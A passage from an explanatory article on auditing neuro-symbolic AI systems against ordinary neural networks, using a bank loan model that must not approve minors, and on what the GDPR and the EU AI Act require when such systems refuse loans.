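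Sawant and Krejčí raise a different objection, that extracted rules often explain "an approximation of the model's decision boundary" and not the computation inside the model. They have in mind systems such as NeSyFOLD, which works on an image classifier after training. It records which of the classifier's pattern detectors are on for each image and learns rules from these records, such as "bedroom if there is a bed and a pillow and no sink". It names each detector after the labelled object that best overlaps with the parts of the images the detector responds to. Even the best match may be poor, so an auditor would have to test whether the detector named "bed" responds to beds.

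This objection doesn't apply to a system that computes its answers from the rules, as an LNN or DeepProbLog does. The point about symbols applies to any system with neural predicates, including the LNNs that Riegel and colleagues planned. If the bank takes the age from a typed birth date, an auditor who examines the chain along with the weights and bounds covers nearly everything that matters. If the age comes from a scanned card, the chain leaves out the step where the network could mistake a minor for an adult.

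### Compared with an ordinary network

If the only question is how often minors get loans, built-in logic adds little, because several of these tests work equally well on a network without it. The auditor can submit applications from 300 minors and count the approvals, and if there are none, the same 1% limit applies. A verifier can analyse an ordinary network if it is small enough, and a check on the birth date can block the output of any system.

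A readable rule helps more when the network fails. If a neuro-symbolic network approves a minor, the auditor can look up the value of "adult" for that applicant. If it is 1, the predicate is wrong. If it is 0, the fault is in the gate or somewhere after it. An ordinary network seldom has a single unit for "adult". As Sawant and Krejčí explain, concepts are usually spread over many units, and one unit may respond to several unrelated things.

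The tools for ordinary networks give less direct answers:

- LIME slightly varies one applicant's data and fits a simple formula to the resulting decisions. SHAP estimates how much each item of data contributed. Both often treat related items, such as age and years in work, as independent, and equally accurate models can produce very different rankings.
- A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a layer's activity. It can show that the layer contains information about age, but not that the network uses it.
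- Activation patching copies internal activity from one run into another and observes the effect. It gives strong evidence about causes but takes a lot of computation, and most detailed analyses of this kind cover small models or narrow tasks.

People can edit ordinary networks too. With a method called SHIFT, they can remove the parts of a network that respond to feminine pronouns, so that it relies less on gender when it predicts someone's profession. But they first have to find those parts and work out what they do. In a neuro-symbolic network, the designers have already named the part to edit, although the name may be wrong.

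A tested predicate is also reusable. If the bank adds a rule against overdrafts for minors, the evidence about "adult" still applies as long as the predicate stays the same and the applicants are similar. With an ordinary network, the bank would probably have to retrain and test the new behaviour from the start.

The main danger of a readable rule is that people may skip the tests. Sawant and Krejčí note that users often trust the output of LIME and SHAP too much, and users could easily do the same with a rule in plain words. Even so, Sawant and Krejčí think that networks designed to be interpretable may be a more practical route to auditable AI than analysis after training, if the designs don't reduce capability too much.

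### What the law asks for

When a bank in the EU refuses someone a loan by purely automated means, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives that person a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that this right required the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria to explain, in an understandable way, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to a person's data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result could help.

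If the extracted rules disagree with the network, they do not describe the procedure the bank actually applied, so comparing the two is directly relevant to this duty. The bank can find out how different data would have changed the result by running the network again with, for example, a higher income. The printed rules alone would give a reliable answer only if they are faithful to the network.

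Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further because it also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. It entitles people to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses and the decision seriously affects them. The list includes systems that assess creditworthiness.

This right probably has little effect yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but for uses on this list, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and the requirements for those systems, to 2 December 2027. The amendment didn't change Article 86, but the article depends on that classification. Until December 2027, a refused applicant will mostly have to rely on the GDPR and national law.

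Most loan systems on the market by that date will fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether retraining the same design on new data would count as such a change, even though retraining can change what a rule means.

The predicate test may matter most for the explanation. If the bank tells a 19-year-old that it refused her loan because she is under 18, the stated reason is false, even though every step in the chain of inferences may be accurate. The check on birth dates would not have caused this error, but it can't correct it, because it can only block loans to minors, not reverse refusals.
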